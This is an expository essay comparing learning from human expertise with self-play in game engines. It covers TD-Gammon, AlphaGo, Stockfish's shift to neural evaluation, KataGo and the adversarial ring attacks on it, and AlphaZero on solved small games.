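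Theory gave little reason to expect this to work well. The proofs that such a rule finds the right answer covered only simple linear networks, and a program that learns from its own games might settle on bad habits that happen to work against itself. An untrained network also moves at random, so the first games could last hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between competent players.

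### The same network with two kinds of training

*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) compares two sets of identical networks that received only the raw board, with no hand-made features. One set learned from more than 15,000 positions in which an expert had picked the best move, and the other learned from self-play using TD(λ). The largest self-play network, with 40 hidden units (the units between input and output), played 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation.

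On 500 test positions, the expert-trained networks chose the expert's move more often. Tesauro put little trust in this test, because a network could score well by learning the expert's arbitrary or mistaken preferences. He then had the networks play 10,000 games each against Gammontool. The best self-taught network won 66.2% and the best expert-trained one won 59.4%. In 10,000 games between those two, the self-taught network won 55%.

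Tesauro estimated that a human beginner would win about 40% of games against Gammontool, a decent intermediate player 60% and an expert 75%. The expert-trained network was therefore much weaker than an expert. This complicates the argument from games, which holds that a system trained to satisfy experts inherits their errors. A perfect copy of an expert would have won about 75% of games even with the expert's errors, so the network lost mainly because it copied experts poorly.

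Tesauro's observations suggest one reason. The expert-trained network had learned its teacher's slow, blocking style, which often led to complicated positions that the expert could handle but the network could not. The self-taught network tended to race and attack, and it had practised the positions that this style produced. Tesauro did not test this explanation separately, but it would apply even if the expert had never made a mistake.

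Self-play had no such advantage in the simplest part of the game, when the two sides have passed each other and are only removing checkers from the board. Tesauro could calculate the best move exactly in these positions. With enough hidden units, self-taught networks matched networks trained on about 1,700 expert choices, but did not clearly surpass them. Removing as many checkers as possible is nearly always right in this phase, so an expert is a very good teacher.

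### Human features as inputs, human judgements as targets

The self-taught network with 40 hidden units and no hand-designed features only matched Neurogammon, splitting a 10,000-game match evenly. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the inputs of a self-taught network. When his 1992 article went to press, that network was winning 71% of its games against Gammontool and was still improving. The four results make a rough two-by-two comparison.

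| Wins against Gammontool | Trained on expert judgements | Trained on self-play results |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board only | 59.4% | 66.2% |
| Raw board and hand-made features | 65% (Neurogammon) | 71%, still rising |

Training on results instead of expert judgements added six or seven percentage points in each row. Including the features added about five in each column, so the human concepts helped nearly as much as the change of training. These gaps are only approximate because Neurogammon differed from the other networks in some details, including how it encoded the board.

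The network with features became TD-Gammon 1.0. In late 1991 it lost 13 points over 51 games against Robertie, Magriel and Malcolm Davis, who was then rated eleventh in the world. It lost about a quarter of a point per game, whereas Robertie estimated that the best earlier commercial program would lose 0.66. Version 2.0, which trained for much longer and searched a little way ahead, lost 7 points over 38 games at the 1992 World Cup. Version 2.1 then finished a 40-game session against Robertie one point behind. The version that came close to the best humans relied on human concepts, but Tesauro does not separate the effect of the features from that of the search and the extra training. A few dozen games are also a small sample when dice are involved.

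A network that trains on results can give such features more or less weight than experts would, as with the king-safety counts in chess. But when a network is trained to match an expert's choices, even a move better than the expert's counts as an error. Human judgements set a limit in that sense, although the network in Tesauro's experiment never got near it.

### How the first AlphaGo used human games

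Tesauro suggested in 1992 that learning from both expert examples and results might work better than learning from either alone. The first AlphaGo did this in three stages, described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016).

In the first stage, a policy network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions in games played online on the KGS Go Server. It predicted 57.0% of moves correctly on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. The network reached 55.7% with only the board and the recent moves as input, so hand-made features mattered much less than in backgammon.

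A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. Training made it more likely to play the moves it had made in games it won, and less likely to play those it had made in games it lost. The trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

The third stage produced the value network, which learned to predict the winner. The researchers first tried to train it on the human games, but it memorised their results. Its error was 0.19 on games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. They then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself, and trained the value network on only one position from each. The two errors became almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. There were too few human games to train the value network well, regardless of their quality.

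AlphaGo worked best with a mixture of learning from experts and learning from results. Within its search, the policy network that had only imitated people worked better than the stronger one that had gone on to self-play. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on the single best one, which left the search with too few candidates. For evaluating positions, however, a value network based on the stronger player's games worked better than one based on the imitator's games.

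### How AlphaGo Zero learned without human games

In 2017 DeepMind dropped both the human games and the hand-made features. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the resulting program, AlphaGo Zero. It learned in much the same way as its successor, AlphaZero, by repeating the following loop.

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move, the search makes 1,600 passes through the possible continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
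2. For the first thirty moves of a game, the engine picks each move at random, in proportion to how often the search visited it. After that, it plays the most visited move.
3. The program stores every position together with the search's visit shares and the result of the game.
4. Training draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network towards those visit shares and results.
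5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next games.

The loop works because search improves on the network's first choice. Suppose the network gives a good move a probability of 5%, but 60% of the search's visits go to that move. Training then pushes the network's probability towards 60%. In the next similar position, the search starts with that move and can use its passes to explore what comes afterwards. If the value estimates are wrong, the search will favour bad moves until the results of finished games correct the estimates.

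AlphaGo Zero's network therefore still learns to choose moves by imitation, but it imitates its own search. Unlike a fixed collection of human games, the search improves as the network does. Game results train the value estimates, which guide the search.

### Self-play against human games in Go

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture on human games from KGS. They tested both networks on a separate set of professional games, measuring how often each network's highest-ranked move matched the professional's and how far its predictions of the winner were from the actual results. On the second measure, always predicting an even game gives an error of 0.25.

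| Network | Predicts the professional's move | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger network, self-play, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-taught network predicted professionals' moves less accurately than the human-trained network, but it was better at predicting who would win. (A sentence in the paper's main text states that the human-trained network predicted winners better, but the figures in the paper's tables show the opposite.) The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours of training.

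As in backgammon, agreement with experts was a poor way to compare an imitator with a network that learned some other way, but it can still be useful for comparing two imitators. The first AlphaGo won many more games as its policy network got better at predicting human moves. AlphaGo Zero's larger, stronger network also agreed with professionals slightly more often than its smaller one, so AlphaGo Zero did not move steadily further from human play as it improved.

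AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, was rated 4,858. The rating gap between Zero and Master implies an expected score of about 87% for Zero, which won their match 89–11.

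Much of this strength came from the search. When the larger network played the move it gave the highest probability, without looking ahead, its rating was only 3,055, slightly below that of the 2015 version of AlphaGo.

### What else differed between the networks

The 100–0 score is the best-known of these results, but it is the weakest evidence about the effect of learning from human games, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older type of network. Silver and colleagues measured how much the network mattered by training four networks on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games. A newer design, the residual network, added more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. Those gains may not simply add up in other conditions, but they are large compared with the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero.

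The comparison with the human-trained network avoids this problem because the architecture was identical, but the amount of data differed. At roughly 150 moves a game, 4.9 million games contain more than 700 million positions, compared with the 30 million human positions that the first AlphaGo was trained on. The imbalance was even greater in backgammon, where Tesauro's largest self-taught network trained on more than ten million positions and the expert-trained networks on about 15,000.

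Self-play also used much more computation. At 1,600 passes through the network for each move, AlphaGo Zero's first run used about a trillion passes, which training on existing human games does not need. Self-play also gave the network more detailed training targets, because the search gives every move a share of its visits, while a human game shows only one move for each position. The human games, from KGS, were by amateurs, and the researchers gave the games' results very little weight in training to keep the network from memorising them. That probably made the human-trained network worse at predicting winners.

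Some of this imbalance comes from the amount of data self-play can produce. Experts can label a limited number of positions, but a program can keep generating new ones as long as someone pays for the computers. This is close to Sutton's point about methods that use growing amounts of computation. The comparisons show that self-play was the better way to build a strong engine. They don't show how much of the imitators' weakness came from human error, because they didn't include a network trained on hundreds of millions of positions labelled by the best professionals.

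AlphaGo Master better shows how human examples affect a system that later learns from results. It had the same type of network, search and self-play training as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by imitating human games and used hand-made features and rollouts. It still beat professional players 60–0, so starting from human play did not keep it at a human level. Zero's large margin over Master might mean that the human material did some lasting harm, but the winning version of Zero also had a particularly large network and 40 days of training, and the match does not separate these causes.

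### Whether backgammon makes self-play easy

For years after TD-Gammon, self-play had few comparable successes in other games. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) argued that much of TD-Gammon's success was due to the game itself. To test this, they replaced TD(λ) with about the simplest learning method available. They started with a champion network whose 3,980 weights were all zero, added random noise to the weights to make a challenger, and had the two play a few games. If the challenger won enough of them, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. Then they repeated the process.

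After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair's best network won about 45%. They believed this was close to the level of Tesauro's 1992 networks, which would mean TD(λ) had not been essential.

Tesauro (1998) replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* by testing his old networks against Pubeval. The one with 20 hidden units, the same number as Pollack and Blair's, won about 56% of its games, and the one with 40 won 60%. He estimated the difference at 400 to 550 points on the tournament rating scale, roughly the gap between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, his best network won 41% and its weights stayed very small. A network with such small weights behaves much like a simple weighted sum, so it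 can learn that a point is valuable but not that its value depends on where the other checkers are.

That reply restored the credit due to TD(λ), but it did not answer the point about backgammon. Pollack and Blair had estimated the winning chances at different stages of their champion's games against itself. As long as the two sides could still hit each other, each side's chance typically stayed between 15% and 85%, so almost every move had consequences the program could learn from. In many other games, an early blunder effectively decides the result. The dice also push a program into positions it would never choose. Without them, a program that plays itself can repeat the same few kinds of game or settle for draws, which Pollack and Blair called "mediocre stable states".

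Tesauro had said much the same about dice in 1995. They made the program explore, helped bring even random games to an end, and meant that a small change in the position usually changed the chance of winning only slightly. He expected chess and Go to be harder, and thought self-play in those games would need an artificial source of variety. Early results in Go were consistent with this, as two programs that learned from self-play, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level.

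AlphaGo Zero showed that self-play does not need dice, but it also supported Tesauro's guess about variety. The engine chose its first thirty moves partly at random, and before each search it mixed noise into the network's move probabilities at a weight of one quarter. Any legal move might then be tried, and the search could still reject the bad ones. Go also shares some of backgammon's conveniences. The half point in White's compensation rules out draws, and DeepMind stopped any game that reached 722 moves. However, AlphaZero soon learned chess, which does have draws, so self-play does not require a game without them.

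All three games, however, have exact rules, so a program can easily play millions of games and determine for certain who won each one. Tesauro warned in 1995 that other applications might lack this advantage. A system learning to trade in a financial market, for example, might have only a fixed amount of history to learn from.

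## Hand-written chess evaluation and the networks that replaced it

Chess programmers could also generate as many games as computing time allowed, but for decades they mostly used games to test evaluations that people had written. This worked so well that, until 2017, no engine with a learned evaluation could compete with the best engines that used hand-written ones.

### Adding up a position

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, turned ordinary chess advice into a sum. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. A side loses 0.5 for each pawn that its other pawns cannot easily protect and gains 0.1 for each legal move it has. The program subtracts Black's total from White's. Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 rough estimates. He also listed an exposed king as a weakness but did not assign it a number, so the example below subtracts 0.3 for each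 pawn missing from the king's shelter.

| Term | Position | Contribution to White's score |
|---|---|---|
| Material | White has one extra pawn | +1.0 |
| Pawn structure | White has two more weak pawns than Black | −1.0 |
| Mobility | White has 28 legal moves and Black has 36 | −0.8 |
| King safety | Black's king has lost two of its sheltering pawns | +0.6 |
| Total | | −0.2 |

By this count Black is slightly better off, despite being a pawn down. Shannon didn't expect such a formula to be right about every position. He wrote that the principles behind it were generalizations from many games, and that probably "any chess principle can be contradicted by particular counter examples".

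Search corrects many of the formula's errors. Suppose White can capture a second pawn, which raises the total to +0.8, but Black can then take an undefended knight, which lowers it to −2.2. A program that looks one move ahead for each side will reject the capture without a better formula. A deep enough search will also reject mistakes that take more moves to punish.

Errors that take longer to show up are harder to correct. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking ahead one more move by each side multiplies the number of lines by roughly a thousand. Pruning greatly reduces that number, but beyond some depth the engine has to rely on the formula.

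### How test games chose Stockfish's terms

A 2022 copy of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation is built much like Shannon's but has far more terms. Most terms have one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame. In the middlegame, a knight that can reach no useful squares lowers the score by 62 of the program's internal units, while one that can reach eight raises it by 37. A passed pawn, which has no enemy pawns in its way, adds 2 units on its starting row and 284 when it is one step from becoming a queen.

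The program scores king safety with a separate formula. It adds up points of danger, such as 183 for each poorly defended square around the king, and subtracts 873 if the attacker has no queen. It then squares the total and divides by 4,096 to get the main middlegame penalty. A king with 1,000 points of danger therefore gets a penalty of 244 units. If the attacker's queen disappears, the danger drops to 127 points and the penalty to about 4. A chess coach would recognise the ideas that several attackers are more dangerous together than counted one by one, and that a player whose king is in trouble should try to exchange queens.

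However, the developers kept these terms because they made the engine stronger, not because a coach would approve. Comments in the code roughly estimate how much Elo parts of the king formula added. The rule about the missing queen added about 24 points and the count of weak squares about 15, but four other parts added only half a point each. No human player could notice half a point. Even a test of 100,000 games typically leaves an uncertainty of about one Elo point in either direction, so detecting so small a gain would take several hundred thousand games.

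Stockfish can run tests of this size because volunteers lend their computers to Fishtest, its testing system. A developer proposes a change, and the new version plays the old one until the results are clear enough to accept or reject it. Developers usually test changes in fast games first and then in slower ones, and Stockfish's *Creating my first test* prescribes the same order for new networks. For version 15, Stockfish's developers tried nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, and volunteers' computers played about a billion games in a year. Those changes included work on the search and on neural networks, so the numbers don't measure how often chess principles succeeded. They do suggest that most of the developers' ideas were not worth keeping, and that the engine improved because the tests rejected them.

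People wrote Stockfish's evaluation, but they used game results to decide much of what stayed in it, so it is a poor example of an engine built purely on expert judgement.

Hand-written evaluation was also hard to beat. Silver and colleagues review several earlier programs that learned their evaluations. Giraffe, which learned by self-play, reached about the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster. DeepChess learned from human expert games and reached strong grandmaster level, still well short of the top engines. One difficulty was that a neural network takes much longer to calculate than a hand-written sum, which leaves less time to search deeper.

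### AlphaZero's two matches against Stockfish

In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing 72. It played White in 25 of its wins. AlphaZero had trained for nine hours and, according to Silver and colleagues' measurements, had overtaken Stockfish after four.

Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* includes a long objection to the match conditions from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. Each engine had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its system for spending extra time at critical moments. The Stockfish version was a year old and ran on more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested, with too little memory for storing positions it had already searched. Romstad expected that normal conditions would have produced many more draws.

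Romstad also objected to comparing the engines at all, calling it "apples to orangutans". AlphaZero ran on TPUs, chips that Google had designed for neural networks and did not sell. Romstad also thought the four-hour training time was misleading because of the amount of hardware involved. DeepMind had used 5,000 TPUs to generate the training games.

DeepMind ran a larger match under better conditions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the results in December 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

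| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Lead implied by the score | 100 Elo | 52 Elo |
| Time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's memory for searched positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Stockfish's processing | 64 threads | 44 processor cores |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%, though slower games tend to produce more of them anyway. AlphaZero's lead was about half what it had been. ChessBase reported a performance of +104 Elo in the second match, but that doesn't fit the score. AlphaZero also won by a similar margin against the latest development version of Stockfish, so the original version's age had not mattered much. Stockfish did better with a strong library of opening moves. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that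 this version won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero had Black, but still lost the match.

The hardware objection is harder to settle, since neither program could run on the hardware that suited the other. Silver and colleagues estimate that one of AlphaZero's four TPUs was about as fast as a Titan V, a graphics card that anyone could buy. They also found that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, when it examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions. Pete reports that Stockfish outscored AlphaZero only when it had thirty times as long.

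That is a good answer about the match, but it does not reduce the computing power needed for training. Daylen Yang, a Stockfish contributor, told Scientific American in *“Superhuman” AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games* that AlphaZero could learn chess knowledge automatically, "at least if you have Google's 5,000 TPUs".

Even a fair match could not have shown how much the hand-written terms weakened Stockfish, because the two engines also searched differently. One hint came from the grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who told Doggers that in most of the games he had seen, Stockfish's evaluation showed no sign of trouble for about twenty moves while AlphaZero was already winning. Search cannot correct this kind of error because the consequences come too late for it to reach.

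A neural network was not certain to improve Stockfish, which used alpha-beta search. Alpha-beta passes a single evaluation up from the end of the best line, so one serious misjudgment by the network can decide the move. AlphaZero's search averages many evaluations, so some of the errors can cancel. Silver and colleagues suggested this as a reason neural networks might work better with AlphaZero's search.

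Outside DeepMind, a volunteer project called Leela Chess Zero built an open-source engine on AlphaZero's methods. By 2020 it was about as strong as Stockfish. Leela beat Stockfish 106–94 in the final of an event that began in March (*Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*). That summer, nearly three years after AlphaZero's first match, Stockfish was still using its hand-written evaluation when it won the final of a major championship, the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), by 53.5–46.5 (*The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*).

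### A network inside Stockfish

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers replaced the engine's hand-written evaluation with a neural network and left the rest unchanged, which allowed a comparison that wasn't possible from the AlphaZero matches. Both versions ran on ordinary processors, so any difference in strength came from the evaluation and the time it took to calculate.

They used a design from shogi called NNUE, short for efficiently updatable neural network. Its basic inputs record which pieces stand on which squares. The first layer adds together one list of numbers for each piece, and most moves change only one or two pieces. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program subtracts the list for a knight on g1 and adds the list for a knight on f3 instead of recalculating the whole layer. The remaining layers are small.

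Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, puts the speed of Stockfish with NNUE at more than 50 million positions a second, about half its speed with the hand-written sum and 500 times the speed of Leela.

The network won the 60,000-game test by 93 Elo. Stockfish's developers ran a second test of 40,000 games, with twice as much time and eight threads instead of one, and the network won by 89 Elo. The improvement over the previous release soon passed 100 points. Copeland compares this to two years of normal progress in under a month.

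One outside test was less impressive. Before the merger, Chess.com ran a 600-game tournament among Leela, Stockfish with NNUE and the ordinary Stockfish. They finished in that order, but so close together that Copeland calls them nearly indistinguishable. The networks were still improving quickly then. An engine's gains against its own previous version also tend to shrink against other opponents.

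The new evaluation learned to predict the scores from Stockfish's own searches, so it was not self-taught in AlphaZero's sense. Those scores are better than the ones the formula gives without a search. In the example with the undefended knight, the formula gives +0.8 after White takes the pawn, whereas a search gives −2.2. A network trained on many such scores learns to recognise some of these problems without searching. As with AlphaGo Zero, the better network then improves the search.

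The hand-written evaluation therefore helped train the network that replaced it. Experts influenced the training scores only indirectly, through the terms that Stockfish's search applied at the end of every line. If those terms contained an error whose consequences appeared too many moves later for the search to find, the network would have learned the error too. The developers had some protection against this because they judged networks by test games, so they could still reject a network that closely matched the old scores.

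### Leela's data and the end of the hand-written code

For a while Stockfish used both evaluations. Keeping the hand-written one for positions where one side was far ahead in material added another 20 Elo, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. In those positions a rough answer was usually good enough, and the hand-written evaluation was faster.

The next large change was to the source of the training scores. Leela's volunteers had published their data under an open licence, and in June 2021 Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish had adopted a network trained on it. For version 14, Stockfish's developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. Leela had learned by self-play, without a hand-written evaluation, so some of what Stockfish's network learned no longer came from the old terms, even indirectly.

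In 2023 the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation, which by then was about 250 Elo weaker than the network. By the Elo formula, an engine that relied on it would have scored about 19% against one that used the network. Deleting it weakened the engine by only 1.7 to 2.4 Elo in three tests of 100,000 games each, because the engine hardly used it any more. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* gives the developers' explanation and test results.

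The developers accepted that small loss because the code made up about a quarter of Stockfish and needed maintenance. They had kept it unchanged through five releases, partly because they hoped to get ideas from it for new network inputs or for the search, but they wrote that this hope "did not materialize".

Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, was the first official version without the hand-written evaluation, which by then was used only for positions that were easy to decide. A second, smaller network replaced it for those positions.

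### The strongest engines in 2026

Stockfish is still the leading engine. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports a 59–41 win over Reckless, a relative newcomer, in a match that ended in April 2026. It was Stockfish's twelfth season title in a row. In the previous final, Stockfish beat Leela with 36 wins, 43 draws and 21 losses. A newer release, Stockfish 19, gains up to 44 Elo over version 18 in the developers' own tests.

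The developers trained version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. The strongest chess engine therefore combines a network that learns to reproduce a self-taught engine's scores with a search that people designed and tested. It also beats the engine that supplies those scores, presumably because its small, fast network leaves time to search many more positions.

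Training a network by imitation doesn't necessarily limit an engine to the strength of what the network imitates. Stockfish's network is trained this way, but search can correct its errors during a game, and developers replace it when another network wins more. The evaluations it learns to imitate can also improve, as those from AlphaGo Zero's search did.

Human ideas about chess have also returned as inputs to the network. In version 18, Stockfish's developers added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat. In version 19, they removed the redundant ones and added inputs that describe pairs of pawns. Programmers once had to set the value of a threat or a weak pawn themselves, but now they only make it easier for the network to learn that value. The releases changed too many other things to show how much these inputs contributed.

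Stockfish's hand-written principles hurt its play much less than one might expect from the argument from games. Search could override a principle during a game, and developers could remove it between versions if the engine tested better without it. Neither correction depended on whether the engine's play looked sensible to an expert.

The principles were limited more by how much a person can write down than by mistaken advice. A test can show that a penalty should be reduced or removed, but it cannot add a relationship between pieces that nobody has thought to put into the code. The network could learn such relationships from its training positions, and within three years the hand-written terms were worth only about two Elo points.

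## Where self-taught engines fail and human concepts help

Stockfish's developers deleted their hand-written chess knowledge with almost no loss of playing strength, but in Go, human concepts saved the engine KataGo a good deal of training. KataGo learned by self-play, starting from random moves, and its creator, David Wu, also built in a few ideas that human players use. Although KataGo is superhuman, it has a well-studied weakness that a person can exploit without a computer's help.

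### Go concepts in KataGo

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presents KataGo, an engine designed to learn like AlphaZero but with less computation. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, had taken about 74 GPU-years to train, the equivalent of one graphics processor working for 74 years. KataGo surpassed it after about 1.4 GPU-years. Much of the saving came from general improvements to the training and the network, but some came from knowledge of Go.

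Part of that knowledge went into the inputs. Players capture a connected group of stones by occupying its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo's inputs mark every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, so the network doesn't have to learn to count liberties up to three. Other inputs mark stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, a simple chase that AlphaGo Zero learned late. People chose these facts because they matter to human players, but a program calculates them exactly, and they include no human judgment about which move is best.

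AlphaZero's network predicts the winner. Wu also trained KataGo's network to predict who will own each point on the board at the end and what the final score will be. These extra predictions help with the credit problem. Suppose Black loses because the network misjudged one group in the lower left corner. The result shows only that Black lost, so training lowers the evaluation without identifying which part of the board was responsible. The final ownership of each point shows that the prediction was wrong in the lower left but correct nearly everywhere else.

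Wu measured each component's contribution by retraining KataGo without it for about two days and comparing playing strength at equal amounts of self-play computation.

| Component removed | Elo lost | Training needed for the same strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score predictions | 190 | 1.65 times as much |
| Layers that combine information from the whole board | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and two small rules about passing | 161 | 1.55 times |
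| Varying the amount of search from move to move | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Forced exploration of unlikely moves, with a correction for it in training | 53 | 1.25 times |

If the effects multiply, the two components specific to Go cut the computation needed for training by a factor of about 2.6. The estimate is rough, because Wu was limited to short runs and removed several things at once. The ownership and score predictions still helped at the end of those runs, when the engine was about as strong as a human professional. The experiment shows that an engine without the Go knowledge would take longer to reach the same strength, but not whether it would eventually catch up. TD-Gammon's hand-made features had helped in a similar way, as inputs to a network that learned from results.

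### Predicting ownership and being rewarded for it

Learning to predict territory affects KataGo's play indirectly, by improving how the network represents the board, but KataGo is not rewarded for taking territory. When the network predicts that Black will own a point and White ends up with it, training corrects the prediction. This does not push KataGo to fight for that point, because the search gives no credit for owning it. KataGo can still give up a corner to win the game, and the ownership prediction only has to be right about who gets the corner.

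The final score has a more direct effect, because Wu made it a small part of what KataGo tries to maximize. On a full-sized board, the search adds the following bonus to the usual +1 for a win or −1 for a loss:

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / 19)

Here x is the final margin in points, x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search, and c is a constant that Wu first set to 0.5 and later lowered to 0.4. With c at 0.5 and a predicted margin of zero, a win by half a point is worth about 1.01 and a win by 19 points is worth 1.25. KataGo would take up to about an 11% chance of a narrow loss to turn a certain half-point win into a 19-point win. An engine rewarded only for winning would not take any such risk.

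Wu added the bonus to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps. Of the two uses of human concepts, only the bonus can make the engine rate a move above one that is more likely to win.

### How a ring of stones beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. During its search, it could use KataGo's network to predict likely replies. It first won by making KataGo pass too early when playing without search. The researchers blocked this with a rule about passing and trained a new adversary.

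The new adversary beat KataGo by capturing a ring of its stones. According to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones make a ring, which the adversary then encircles from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

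Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman once it runs more than 128 search iterations per move. With 4,096 iterations, it still lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary trained to beat it. With 10 million, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and the adversary loses to amateurs.

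Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that handicap, a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading engines in the same way, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

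Wu suggested that the cause might be KataGo's use of a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Such a network could learn to judge whether a group is safe by passing information from stone to stone, for example by adding up liberties along the group. That would work for most groups, but on a large ring the information could travel all the way round, so that the network counts the same liberties again. KataGo's special inputs don't help much, because they only cover groups with three liberties or fewer, and a large ring usually has more until shortly before its capture.

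### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play training games, at first 0.08%, started from positions with such rings already on the board. Within months the original adversary had almost stopped winning. But after more training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 search passes per move, using a slightly different version of the same trick.

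Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* after KataGo had trained for longer, and they also tested two others. In one, an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it, for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a new engine by self-play with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new adversaries against each engine.

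| Defence | Passes a move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All three of these adversaries used rings. The vision transformer's defeats show that convolutional networks aren't the whole explanation, although a much larger transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely remaining cause.

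The defences did make attacks harder. An engine could learn to beat any particular adversary with little computation, and in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. More search also helped. FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work, reports in *Beyond the Board* that one adversary won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 passes a move, but only 27% at 65,536.

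Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. It won 91% of games at 512 passes a move, even though KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. Supplying a relevant fact evidently does not ensure that the network learns to use it in every situation.

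As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a Go engine that withstands newly trained adversaries. Shin Jin-seo's handicap wins over KataGo that July aren't relevant to this weakness, since Guancha describes the deciding game as a steady contest for territory.

### Small games with known answers

Nobody knows perfect play in Go, so researchers usually have to judge an engine by how it does against opponents. In smaller games, a program can calculate the best moves exactly. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used two such games to test engines they had trained with AlphaZero's method.

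The two games were Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a vertical grid and try to line up four. Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares, and players take turns picking a square and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top left square loses.

The engines played 60 test games against themselves in Connect Four and 60 on each of two Chomp boards, 9×10 and 10×11. All 180 games contained mistakes. The engine chose a best move 78.5% of the time in Connect Four, 60.9% on the 9×10 Chomp board and 47.4% on the 10×11 board. On both Chomp boards, the first move of every game was wrong.

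The Connect Four figure may slightly understate how well AlphaZero played. The solver ranks faster wins higher, but AlphaZero's training rewards all wins equally, so some of the "mistakes" may have been slower ways to win. This problem doesn't arise in Chomp, where each move from a winning position either keeps the win or gives it away.

On square Chomp boards, the engine found the right move on every winning turn of the example games. Those boards have a simple winning strategy, in which the first player removes everything except the top row and the left column, then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Nobody knows a comparably simple rule for rectangular boards in general, and the engine did not find a substitute for one.

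Kong and colleagues then added the solver's best moves as an extra training target. Perfect games rose from none to 34 of 60 on the 9×10 board and to all 60 on the 10×11 board. Play in Connect Four also improved, but there were still no perfect games. The experiment shows that better labels can help where game results are a poor guide. It is not evidence for human concepts, because the labels came from an exact calculation.

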